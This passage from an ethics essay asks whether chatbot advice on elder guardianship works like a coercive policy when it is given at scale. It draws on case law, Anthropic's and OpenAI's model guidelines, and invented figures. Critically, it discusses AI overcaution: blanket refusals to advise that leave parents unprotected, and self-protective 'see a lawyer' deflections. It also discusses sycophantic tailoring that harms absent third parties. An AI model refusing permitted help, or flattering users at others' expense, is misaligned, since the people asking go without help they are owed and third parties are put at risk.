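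All this helps us add up contributions to harm, but it doesn't show that advice is as grave as coercion. When the torturers press their buttons, the pain follows without anyone else having to decide anything. Suppose instead that an adviser tells a thousand technicians that a shock would do their patients good, and each technician decides whether to press the button. We should certainly add up the adviser's contributions across all thousand patients, but we still don't know whether contributing by advice is as bad as pressing the button.

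Parfit offers a principle that might remove the moral difference. He says that, for moral purposes, I harm someone if they would otherwise have been better off, even if my act is only a remote part of the cause. On that view, an adviser whose words lead to a mother losing her rights has harmed her. But the same would be true of a chatbot that advised only one daughter, so if the principle removes the difference, scale plays no part in removing it.

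The total harm an act causes is also an unreliable guide to how serious a wrong it is. McMahan (2021), in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers*, imagines a thousand Inflictors, each of whom gives a barely perceptible shock to each of a thousand people whom nobody else shocks. Each Inflictor causes as much pain in total as a Harmless Torturer would if the Torturer's individual shocks were also just perceptible. Yet no victim of the Inflictors suffers more than a mild annoyance. McMahan argues that what the Inflictors do is less seriously wrong than what the Torturers do, and he thinks this would be true even if each Inflictor had five thousand victims. The seriousness of adding to people's suffering depends partly on how badly off they are.

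By this standard, mass advice about guardianship remains serious, because each mother who loses her rights loses a great deal. A chatbot that led a million parents to check their teenagers' phones one extra time a year would be closer to the Inflictors. A model that advises the daughter, her brother, the doctor and the evaluator about the same woman is more like the Harmless Torturers, because all four small effects fall on one person.

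### Free choices and binding orders

Someone who rejects Claim B can accept nearly all of this. Forecasting what people will do doesn't make them do it. Road-safety officials know roughly how many drivers will speed over a holiday weekend, but each driver is still free to slow down. If the officials put up signs saying that speeding was fine, we would blame them a good deal, but we would still think the drivers had done the speeding. The factory comparison fails here because people in the town don't choose to get asthma.

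The company may reply that it doesn't matter to the mothers whether their daughters chose freely. That is true, and it is why the 3,000 guardianships count heavily against a company that knew about them. But it doesn't establish Claim B, which says that recommending is morally equal to coercing, because a person can do something very wrong without coercing anyone.

Lawmakers who required adult children to petition for guardianship would be as responsible for the guardianships, or nearly so, as if they had imposed them in person. They would only have issued words, but their law would coerce the daughter into petitioning, so her choice would do little to relieve them of responsibility. Advice carries no such threat, so the legislature is not a counterexample.

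Lawmakers' responsibility doesn't depend on the size of their audience, either. A mayor who orders one constable to lock up one woman is responsible for her imprisonment, although his order reached only one person. A newspaper columnist who persuades thousands of readers that their parents belong in care homes has had far more influence, but we would judge her as someone who gave bad advice to many people. A rule-maker who directs people to coerce is therefore plausibly as responsible as if she had done it herself. The argument fails at the next premise, which extends this responsibility to anyone with a rule-maker's influence.

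### Speech to a crowd

Courts have had to decide how far someone who urges a large audience to do harm shares the guilt of those who do it. These rulings would not apply to the daughter's chatbot, because petitioning for guardianship is legal, but they show which features of mass speech judges have thought important.

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the speaker was a Ku Klux Klan leader who invited a television reporter to a rally on a farm. At the rally, he said that "some revengeance" might be necessary if the government kept suppressing white people. A local station and a national network later broadcast parts of the film. Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating crime or violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to between one and ten years in prison.

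The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a state may punish people for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is aimed at producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Quoting an earlier case, the Court said that teaching the moral necessity of violence is "not the same as preparing a group for violent action".

National television had carried the speech far beyond the farm, but audience size is not part of this test. It could still affect whether the speech meets the likelihood requirement. If each viewer had a one-in-a-million chance of acting on a call to violence, a broadcast to ten million people would probably move someone to act. If that were enough, a state could punish almost any violent opinion that reached enough people. The test prevents this by also requiring that the speech be directed to lawless action and that the action be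 imminent.

The International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda (ICTR) was stricter about far more dangerous speech. *Nahimana et al. v. The Prosecutor* (2007) concerned three men linked to the radio station RTLM, the newspaper Kangura and an extremist political party before and during the 1994 genocide of the Tutsi. One charge was direct and public incitement to commit genocide, which is punishable even if nobody acts on it. The appeal judges upheld convictions on that charge for Ferdinand Nahimana, a founder of RTLM who had failed to prevent or punish his staff's broadcasts, and Hassan Ngeze, the editor of Kangura.

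The station's broadcasts between January and 6 April 1994 had stirred up ethnic hatred, but the judges found that none of them directly incited genocide, as some later ones did. The station presumably had much the same listeners in March as in May, so the difference was in what it called on them to do.

The IRMCT's *Direct and public incitement to commit genocide*, a digest of rulings from the UN body that took over the tribunal's remaining work, explains that the speaker must intend genocide and that the speech must be a direct appeal rather than a vague suggestion. It also reports an appeal by Simon Bikindi, whom the tribunal had convicted for calls he made over a public address system. Bikindi argued that incitement was less grave than genocide because it requires no killing. The judges disagreed in 2010, saying there was no hierarchy between the two crimes.

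This is about as close as the law comes to treating words as equal to deeds. It gives Claim B little support, though, because the equality depends on what the speaker wants and asks for, and a careless chatbot that mentions a petition too readily has no such purpose. The IRMCT's *Public incitement* also states that the size of the audience is not an element of the crime, and that a call to a fairly small crowd in a public place can be enough. The IRMCT's *Inchoate or continuing crime* records that prosecutors do not have to show that the speech was likely to lead to genocide. The Rwandan rulings go further here than the American test, which requires that likelihood.

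Incitement to genocide has to be public to count as this crime. The drafters of the 1948 Genocide Convention removed private incitement from the definition, and the IRMCT digest lists conversations, private meetings and messages as examples of what they excluded. A chatbot that gave the same murderous advice in 100,000 separate conversations might therefore not count as inciting publicly, though a prosecutor could argue that a service open to everybody reaches the public.

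The third defendant's case bears most directly on scale. Jean-Bosco Barayagwiza, a lawyer and party leader, had supervised roadblocks and told the militiamen there to stop and kill Tutsi. Only the men at the roadblocks heard him, so this wasn't public incitement. The ICTR judges instead found him guilty of instigating genocide, which requires that the words substantially contributed to actual killings, because the men had carried out his instructions. He was therefore guilty of genocide itself, even though he had spoken to only a few people.

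### From explaining to confining

Recommending a guardianship is one of several ways an AI can take part in it. The table orders five of them by how close the AI comes to coercing the mother.

| What the AI does | What still has to happen before anyone coerces the mother |
|---|---|
| Explains guardianship | The daughter decides to seek it, prepares a petition, files it and persuades a court |
| Recommends guardianship | The daughter accepts the advice, prepares a petition, files it and persuades a court |
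| Drafts the petition | The daughter approves and files it, and a court grants it |
| Files the petition on her instruction | A court grants it |
| Confines the mother itself | Nothing |

An explanation leaves the whole decision to the daughter, even if it gave her the idea. But an explanation that left out the gentler options would amount to an unstated recommendation.

Drafting is closer to the coercion than recommending is, because the court will read the AI's words. If the draft says that the mother "repeatedly endangers herself" when she has left the gas on twice, the AI has helped to make the case against her. But the order in the table isn't always the order of blame, because an AI that talks an undecided daughter into petitioning may affect the outcome far more than one that types up a petition for a daughter who made up her mind months ago.

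When the AI files the petition, the daughter's instruction matters a great deal. If she has read the document and says "send it", the AI is acting roughly as a courier. If she says "file whatever you think best", she hands over the decision that made the earlier cases less grave. Her local knowledge then no longer informs that decision, and the court is the only remaining check.

The last step, in which an AI confines the mother, is the largest because it also removes the court, the only participant with the authority to confine her. An instruction from the daughter to lock the door would do little to justify it. She would share the blame, but she has no authority to imprison her mother, so she can't give the AI any.

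Multiplying the cases doesn't move any of them down the table. An AI that explains guardianship 100,000 times has still only explained it.

### Adherence instead of audience size

What can bring a recommendation close to coercion is a change in how the people after it behave. The chance of guardianship that one recommendation adds is

(a − b) × j

where a and b are the adherence rate and the share who would have petitioned anyway, as before, and j is the share of petitions that the court grants. All the figures below are invented.

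| Users and court | a | b | j | Added chance of guardianship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users, ordinary court | 14% | 10% | 75% | 3 points |
| Ordinary users, near-automatic court | 14% | 10% | 98% | about 4 points |
| Obedient users, ordinary court | 95% | 10% | 75% | about 64 points |
| Obedient users, near-automatic court | 95% | 10% | 98% | about 83 points |

The formula doesn't include the number of users, so each row is the same for 50 users as for 100,000. A court that approves nearly everything makes little difference as long as the daughters still think for themselves. When both the daughters and the court follow the model's recommendation almost every time, it has nearly the same effect as a binding rule.

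The moral grounds for the difference weaken along with the probabilities. The model controls the outcome, and the daughter doesn't use what she knows about her mother. The court still has its authority but no longer uses it to check anything. The daughter's choice is still free in the sense that nobody has threatened her, and someone who cares only about that will still see a difference. But if her choice was valuable because it might stop a mistake, very little of that value is left. Intention is the exception, because we can't infer what the adviser was trying to do from the fact that people obeyed.

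The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar view about SCHUFA's credit scores in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that the law on automated decisions could be circumvented if the score counted only as a "preparatory act" and the bank's refusal as the decision. A company could then escape the law by passing its output to somebody who almost always follows it. The ruling concerns data protection, not blame, but the same reasoning applies to a human step that has become a formality.

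So the adviser that does the most harm in total may not be the one closest to coercing. Suppose a county agency uses a model in 30 cases a year, its caseworkers petition whenever the model recommends it, and the judge signs almost everything. If each recommendation raises the chance of guardianship by 83 percentage points, the model adds about 25 guardianships. The chatbot with 100,000 ordinary users adds 3,000, which is far worse for the population. But a machine has, in effect, decided the case of each woman in the county's 30 cases, which is true of very few of the mothers in the chatbot's cases.

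A very large audience can still matter indirectly, because it will include some people who do whatever the chatbot tells them. If even one daughter in 1,000 would do so, there would be about 100 of them among the chatbot's 100,000 users. The company could foresee this without knowing who they were. A lawyer with 50 clients would probably never meet one.

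## How should a model advise on coercion if its answers work as a policy?

AI companies already give their models general instructions about how to answer, so deciding how a model should advise on coercion is partly a matter of deciding what those instructions should contain. In *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026 and used in Claude's training, Anthropic accepts much of the thinking behind Claim A. It says that because many people with different intentions and needs write to Claude, Claude's decisions about how to respond are "more like *policies* than individual choices". It suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 users sending the same message and look for the best response to all of them.

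Anthropic gives the example of 1,000 people asking which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when combined. Most of them are probably curious or worried about safety, and the few who mean harm could find the answer elsewhere, so Claude should probably give it. Other requests are so dangerous that Claude should refuse even if only one sender in 1,000, or one in a million, would misuse the answer.

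Some arithmetic shows how strict that is. Let f be the share of senders who would misuse the help, H the harm each of them would do with it, and B the benefit to each of the others. Helping does more harm than good when

f × H > (1 − f) × B

If one in 1,000 people asking a question would misuse the answer, refusing everyone is right only if that person would do more than 999 times as much harm as the answer would do good to each of the others. That is easily true of a recipe for a nerve agent and hardly ever true of an ordinary question. If 20 in 1,000 people asking about guardianship wanted to take a parent's money, refusing to explain it would be right only if each of them would do more than 49 times as much harm as the explanation would do good to each of the others.

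The exercise needs adapting for guardianship. Anthropic's examples mostly sort senders by their intentions, but many of the bad petitions may come from people who mean well and are wrong about their mothers. The mothers stand to lose most and haven't sent a message, so Claude would have to imagine a thousand of them as well as the thousand daughters who wrote.

Other parts of the constitution allow this. Anthropic tells Claude to give weight to the interests of third parties, and compares it to a contractor who builds what clients want but won't violate the safety codes that protect others. It also asks Claude to respect a user's decisions "within their own life and purview", which covers the daughter's job and savings but not her mother's address.

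### The locksmith

Anthropic ranks direct harm as worse than facilitated harm. In its example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches lockpicking to someone who then breaks in. This ranking might seem to weaken the passage on policies. If every answer about guardianship is at worst facilitated harm, Claude could discount the harm from each answer and never notice the total harm from all of them.

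The two passages don't conflict, because the first is about what Claude should evaluate (a way of answering rather than one reply) and the second is about how heavily each harm should count. Anthropic lists both the number of people affected and whether Claude is the proximate cause among the things to weigh. If Claude gave facilitated harm half weight, the 3,000 unjustified guardianships in the last section's example would count as 1,500, which is still much worse than one locked door.

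However, a model could apply the discount twice. Anthropic lists the probability of harm as a separate factor, and the daughter's freedom to ignore the advice already lowers that probability. A further discount because she made the final choice needs another reason. The obvious candidate is the principle of intervening choice, but its foundations are disputed.

The locksmith is also a poor match for an adviser, because he teaches a skill without urging anyone to use it. A locksmith who told a pupil "you should break into number 12" would be much closer to a chatbot that recommends a petition. Anthropic's second distinction helps more here, because it holds Claude to a higher standard for what it volunteers than for what someone requests. Claude would be volunteering if the daughter asked about pill dispensers and it brought up guardianship, but not if she asked it to draft a petition. "Should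 I petition?" falls somewhere in between, since she asks for a verdict but Claude chooses which one to give.

A more serious tension is between influence and candour. Anthropic warns that nudging people towards Claude's own views could have "an outsized effect on society" compared with one person doing the same. But it also calls deliberately vague answers epistemic cowardice and treats them as a breach of honesty. So if Claude thinks the daughter shouldn't petition, it shouldn't hide that view or push it on her. Probably the best it can do is give its view, its reasons and the facts that would change its view, so that she can check whether those facts are true of her mother.

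### OpenAI's five values

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec is now based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

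According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The blogger thezvi quotes a longer passage on the same theme in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. A model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs. The model may raise consequences the user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as a decision she has made. It can tell the daughter how hard guardianship is to undo, but then it has to leave the choice to her.

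The agency in that passage is the user's. Two of the other values cover the mother, since minimising harm includes accounting for foreseeable consequences, and care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. Some of the new examples involve third parties, but they concern privacy. In one, described in Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user's friend Leo has recently stopped drinking, and ChatGPT writes his birthday invitation, to ramen and mini-golf, without mentioning this. Keeping Leo's secret doesn't disadvantage the user. The guardianship question is much harder, because strengthening the daughter's ability to act may mean weakening her mother's. Thezvi complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Guardianship would be a good difficult case to include.

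In the previous year's version, OpenAI (2025) promised not to let anyone use its models for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation" or for undermining human autonomy, and thezvi reports that these red lines haven't changed. They would presumably rule out a law firm's chatbot that talked thousands of families into needless petitions, but they don't obviously apply to ordinary advice that happens to lean one way.

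OpenAI is also wary of the role it would take on if its models' answers were treated as policy. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if models chose which instructions to obey according to the company's idea of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Yet it also says that default behaviours make a model predictable at scale, and that specific guidance reduces variation between answers to similar prompts. A default answer about guardianship will reflect some view of how much danger justifies overriding a parent, even if nobody at OpenAI chose that view.

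One example in the article could mislead a model. A user wants a business plan for a tobacco company, and the approved answer supplies one, while the rejected answer begins with ethical questions. A model that learned from this to keep quiet about ethics might draft the daughter's petition without mentioning her mother's wishes. That would be a bad draft, because a court will ask whether something less restrictive would do. An adviser can raise the mother's wishes as part of drafting the petition well, without lecturing the daughter.

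Both documents describe the companies' aims. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models don't yet fully reflect the new text, and Anthropic acknowledges something similar about Claude.

### Declining to recommend

A model that never recommends coercion, or never gives a verdict on it, still acts as a rule-maker, because a standard refusal given to 100,000 people affects them as consistently as a standard recommendation would. OpenAI's 2025 document told models to default to inaction when two of their highest-level rules conflict. That is sensible for an agent about to delete files, but when an adviser declines to answer, the person who asked still has to do something.

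Refusing to advise can harm people in danger. If, to use invented figures, a refusal discouraged 20 in every 1,000 askers from seeking a guardian their parent needed, then refusing 100,000 askers would leave 2,000 parents without protection. Nobody would trace any of the resulting fires or falls to the chatbot, just as nobody at the Sichuan hospital would have traced a missed prescription to its cautious advice about medicines.

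Anthropic tells Claude never to see an unhelpful answer as automatically safe. It also worries that training Claude always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, might teach it to care more about covering itself than about the person. "See a lawyer" is often good advice on guardianship, but it is a poor answer for someone who can't afford one and doesn't know whether the problem is legal.

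### Considerations without a verdict

A model could instead set out the considerations and leave the daughter to weigh them. This works well for questions of value, such as how much risk her mother would accept to stay at home, but less well for questions of fact. Forgetting two tablets and a gas tap doesn't show that someone lacks capacity, and an adviser who knows this should say so plainly rather than list it as one point among many. The choice and order of points in a list also favour one answer over another.

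Forethought's *AI for decision advice* describes something between a list and a verdict. A researcher at Forethought, an organisation that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, imagined important situations in which people might ask an AI for advice, wrote out the answers he or she would want, and compared them with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The project led to draft text for a model spec or constitution and to two main recommendations:

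- **Challenge the framing.** When the stakes are high, the model should point this out and ask whether the person is approaching the decision in the right way. They might need to involve more people, find out more, consider other options or set up a better process.
- **Flag ethical considerations openly.** If the person is missing or underrating something important, the model should raise it without applying pressure.

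The models did less of both than the researcher wanted. They often began a detailed analysis instead of recognising that they didn't know enough to give a useful one. The comparison measures the models against one person's idea of good advice, so it can't establish that users would have decided better with the answers the researcher preferred. Forethought concedes that a model that raises ethical points too often becomes annoying or seems to push an agenda.

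In the daughter's case, a model can challenge the framing by asking what would keep her mother safe instead of whether she should get guardianship. This matters a good deal because models readily accept the user's framing. The model can flag the ethical point by telling the daughter that her mother could lose the right to choose where she lives, and might never get it back.

### The least coercive step that works

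A firmer policy is to recommend the step that restricts the mother least while still making her safe enough. Guardianship law often requires something similar, as in Washington State. For the gas, the options might range from an automatic shut-off valve to a daily visit from a carer to a court order. The model would recommend the valve if that would make her safe enough.

The policy leaves someone to decide what "safe enough" means, and the steps don't always fall into a neat order. A camera in the kitchen may bother one woman less than a carer she dislikes, and another woman much more. Trying the gentler steps first also takes time. If a parent's chance of a serious accident is 0.5 per cent a week, a four-week trial of the valve and the carer carries a risk of

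1 − 0.995⁴ ≈ 2 per cent

If the risk is 5 per cent a week, the same trial carries a total risk of 18.5 per cent. The policy therefore suits slow dangers but not fast ones, unless the model asks which kind the user faces.

A model could add two conditions before recommending any coercion. The first is lawful process, so it could recommend asking a court for an order but not locking the door and hiding the key. The second is the mother's own account. The model can't hear from her, but it can ask the daughter what her mother said about the gas, and suggest finding out if she doesn't know. The question might also remind the daughter of her aunt's funeral, which she forgot to mention.

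Neither condition is foolproof. A dishonest user can make up the mother's side, and an emergency may not leave time to ask for it. Lawful process can also produce unjust results, so it should be necessary but not sufficient for a recommendation. A father who wants to read his daughter's messages doesn't need a court, which makes it more important for the model to ask what she would say about it.

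### Letting users choose the standard

Perhaps users should settle these questions instead of the company. One user could ask for advice that puts safety first, and another could ask for independence first. OpenAI's current rules leave some room for this. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that users can explicitly ask the model to adopt a particular perspective, but that the model mustn't infer one by guessing what they want to hear.

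Shareholder voting offers a precedent for advice that works as a policy. Investment funds own shares in thousands of companies and can't study every vote, so many buy recommendations from proxy advisers, chiefly Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis. Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen measured how these recommendations affect votes in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016). ISS looked harder at executive pay in companies whose share returns fell below a cutoff, which made a negative recommendation more likely. Companies just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise similar, so Malenko and Shen could separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the pay itself. In 2010 and 2011, a negative ISS recommendation reduced support for a company's pay plan by about 25 percentage points.

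That is strong evidence that a widely used adviser with no vote of its own can have an effect something like a policy's. The effect is also much larger than most measured effects of chatbot advice, probably because a fund has to cast many votes and has little reason to think hard about most of them.

The industry has begun to move away from the single house policy. In October 2025 Glass Lewis announced that from 2027 it would stop issuing recommendations based on one, and would help clients vote according to their own policies or a choice of perspectives. In January 2026 JPMorgan's asset-management arm decided to stop using outside advisers for its US votes and rely on its own AI tool. If other investors do the same with tools built on the same few models, they may again end up sharing an adviser.

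Letting users choose from a menu of standards would make errors less correlated and take some power away from the developer. But while a fund that chooses a voting policy is voting its own shares, a user may be choosing a standard that affects another person. A daughter who chooses "safety first" is choosing the standard that someone else will apply to her mother. A relative who wants the house will choose whichever standard gets it for him, and offering him that choice would be a more open form of sycophancy.

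So users could reasonably choose how blunt the advice is, or how much weight it gives to their own exhaustion, but they shouldn't be able to switch off the protections for the person they want to coerce. If anyone can change those protections, it should be the mother, who could record while she is well how much risk she would accept to stay in her own home. Her daughter could bring that statement to the conversation.

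### Rating answers as policies

Writing a good policy doesn't make a model follow it. Developers train models partly on ratings. A person or another model compares two answers to the same message and picks the better one, and training then makes similar answers more likely.

A rater who sees one conversation can judge whether an answer is clear, kind and accurate, but not how it would work as a rule applied to thousands of people. She doesn't know whether this daughter's mother is incapable or recently bereaved, she never hears from the mother, and she can learn almost nothing about the model's overall bias from one reply. If she takes the daughter's account at face value, she may well prefer the encouraging answer. A thousand careful raters doing the same could train a model whose advice sends far too many families to court.

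Asking more people doesn't solve this by itself. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and changed some passages where they didn't. That brings in a wider range of values, but people also need to see what an answer does to the whole range of those who receive it. Raters could do that roughly as follows:

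1. Researchers write a varied set of people who might all send the same message, including some who are mistaken about the facts and some who are abusive, and estimate how common each type is.
2. Raters read one answer next to the whole set. For each type, they judge what the asker would probably do and what would then happen to the parent.
3. Some raters take the parent's side throughout, so that someone is always looking for what the asker left out.
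4. The developer combines the judgements into one score and gives the answer that score whoever the asker turns out to be.

The table shows how three answers might work out for 1,000 askers. All the figures are invented, though the totals for the first two answers match the earlier rates of 14 and 10 per cent. The conditional answer recommends gentler steps and says when a petition would be right.

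| Type of asker | Number | Petitions after encouragement | Petitions after a refusal to advise | Petitions after a conditional answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentler help would be enough | 700 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| The parent needs a guardian | 280 | 56 | 36 | 50 |
| Wants the parent's money | 20 | 14 | 14 | 12 |
| All | 1,000 | 140 | 100 | 92 |

Let u be the number of petitions that nobody should have filed (the first and third rows), m the number of parents who need a guardian but whose relatives don't petition, and k the number of needless petitions that would be as bad as one missed case. The cost of an answer is then

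u + k × m

This comes to 84 + 224k for encouragement, 64 + 244k for refusing and 42 + 230k for the conditional answer. Refusing is worse than the conditional answer whatever the value of k, because it leads to more needless petitions and more missed cases. Encouragement is better than the conditional answer only if k is above 7. Raters who disagree can then argue about k, which is a moral question. If they only compared a single pair of answers, they might never discover that they disagree about k.

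The shares and the petition rates are the weak point because they would be guesses at first. Developers could improve these estimates with the randomised comparison suggested earlier, if they were confident that neither answer was harmful. The total can also hide severe harm to a few people, so raters should look separately at the parents in the third row. If other models do the rating, they may miss the same problems as the model they are rating.

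OpenAI already tests its models on a small set of scenarios chosen to cover as much of the Model Spec as possible. Rating answers as policies would require many versions of each scenario, and raters would have to read past the first reply. The model can't distinguish between the 1,000 people asking based on one short message, so it would score better by asking a question that separates some of them.

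### An answer to the daughter

Suppose the daughter describes the tablets, the gas and her mother's refusal to leave home, and asks whether she should seek guardianship. A first draft of a good answer might be:

> From what you've told me, I wouldn't petition yet. The gas and the tablets are real dangers, but you may be able to deal with both and leave your mother in charge of her own life. An automatic valve can shut off the gas, a locked dispenser can alert you when she misses a tablet, and she might accept a carer she picks herself. A court would want to know why these aren't enough, so trying them won't be wasted time if you petition later. I'd also ask her doctor to look for something treatable, because infections and new medicines can cause confusion. If she understands what she'd be signing, she could give you a power of attorney. If she can't follow an explanation of the danger, or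 you've tried these measures and she still isn't safe, I'd see a lawyer about an order limited to the decisions she can't make. I wouldn't lock her in, because you have no authority to do that and she could die in a fire. If she's in danger today, I'd call the emergency services. I've only heard your side. What did she say when you asked her about the gas?

This answer includes a view, the facts that would reverse it, and a request for the mother's account. To judge the answer as a policy, we have to imagine different people sending the same message.

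The first is the daughter whose mother left the gas on only in the two weeks after her sister's funeral. The answer serves her well. She buys the valve, and the question at the end prompts her to mention the funeral, so the model can then tell her that guardianship looks unnecessary.

The second is a son whose father has dismissed two carers, can't follow an explanation of the danger, and walked onto a main road last night. The third paragraph of the answer is right for him, but he may stop reading at "I wouldn't petition yet", so the sentence about immediate danger should come first. This adds a few seconds of reading for the other askers. If he then describes the road and the carers, the model should tell him clearly to seek an urgent order, because his father could die during another month of gentler steps.

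The third asker is a nephew who wants his aunt's house. He learns from the answer what a court will ask, and he can lie about having tried the valve and the carer. That information is public, and a court can send someone to visit her, so withholding it from everybody would do more harm than good. The power of attorney is the bigger problem. The draft suggests it because it restricts her less than guardianship does, but it is also the easiest step for him to abuse, since she could sign it at home without a judge seeing it.

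The answer should instead say that the mother needs her own lawyer, who will want to see her alone, and that a second person should be able to check the accounts. If the model presents these steps as what a careful lawyer would normally do, they are neither a needless expense nor an insult, though a rater who saw only the loving daughter's conversation might mark them down as one or the other. Anthropic similarly advises Claude to phrase its caution so that it doesn't accuse the person it is talking to.

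The fourth asker is a daughter who will do whatever the chatbot tells her. Most of the steps it recommends first are easy to reverse, so she loses little if the advice is wrong. But she may keep obeying "I wouldn't petition yet" for two years while her mother gets steadily worse. The answer also needs to tell her to reconsider the decision in four weeks, or sooner if there is another accident, and she is the asker most likely to do so.
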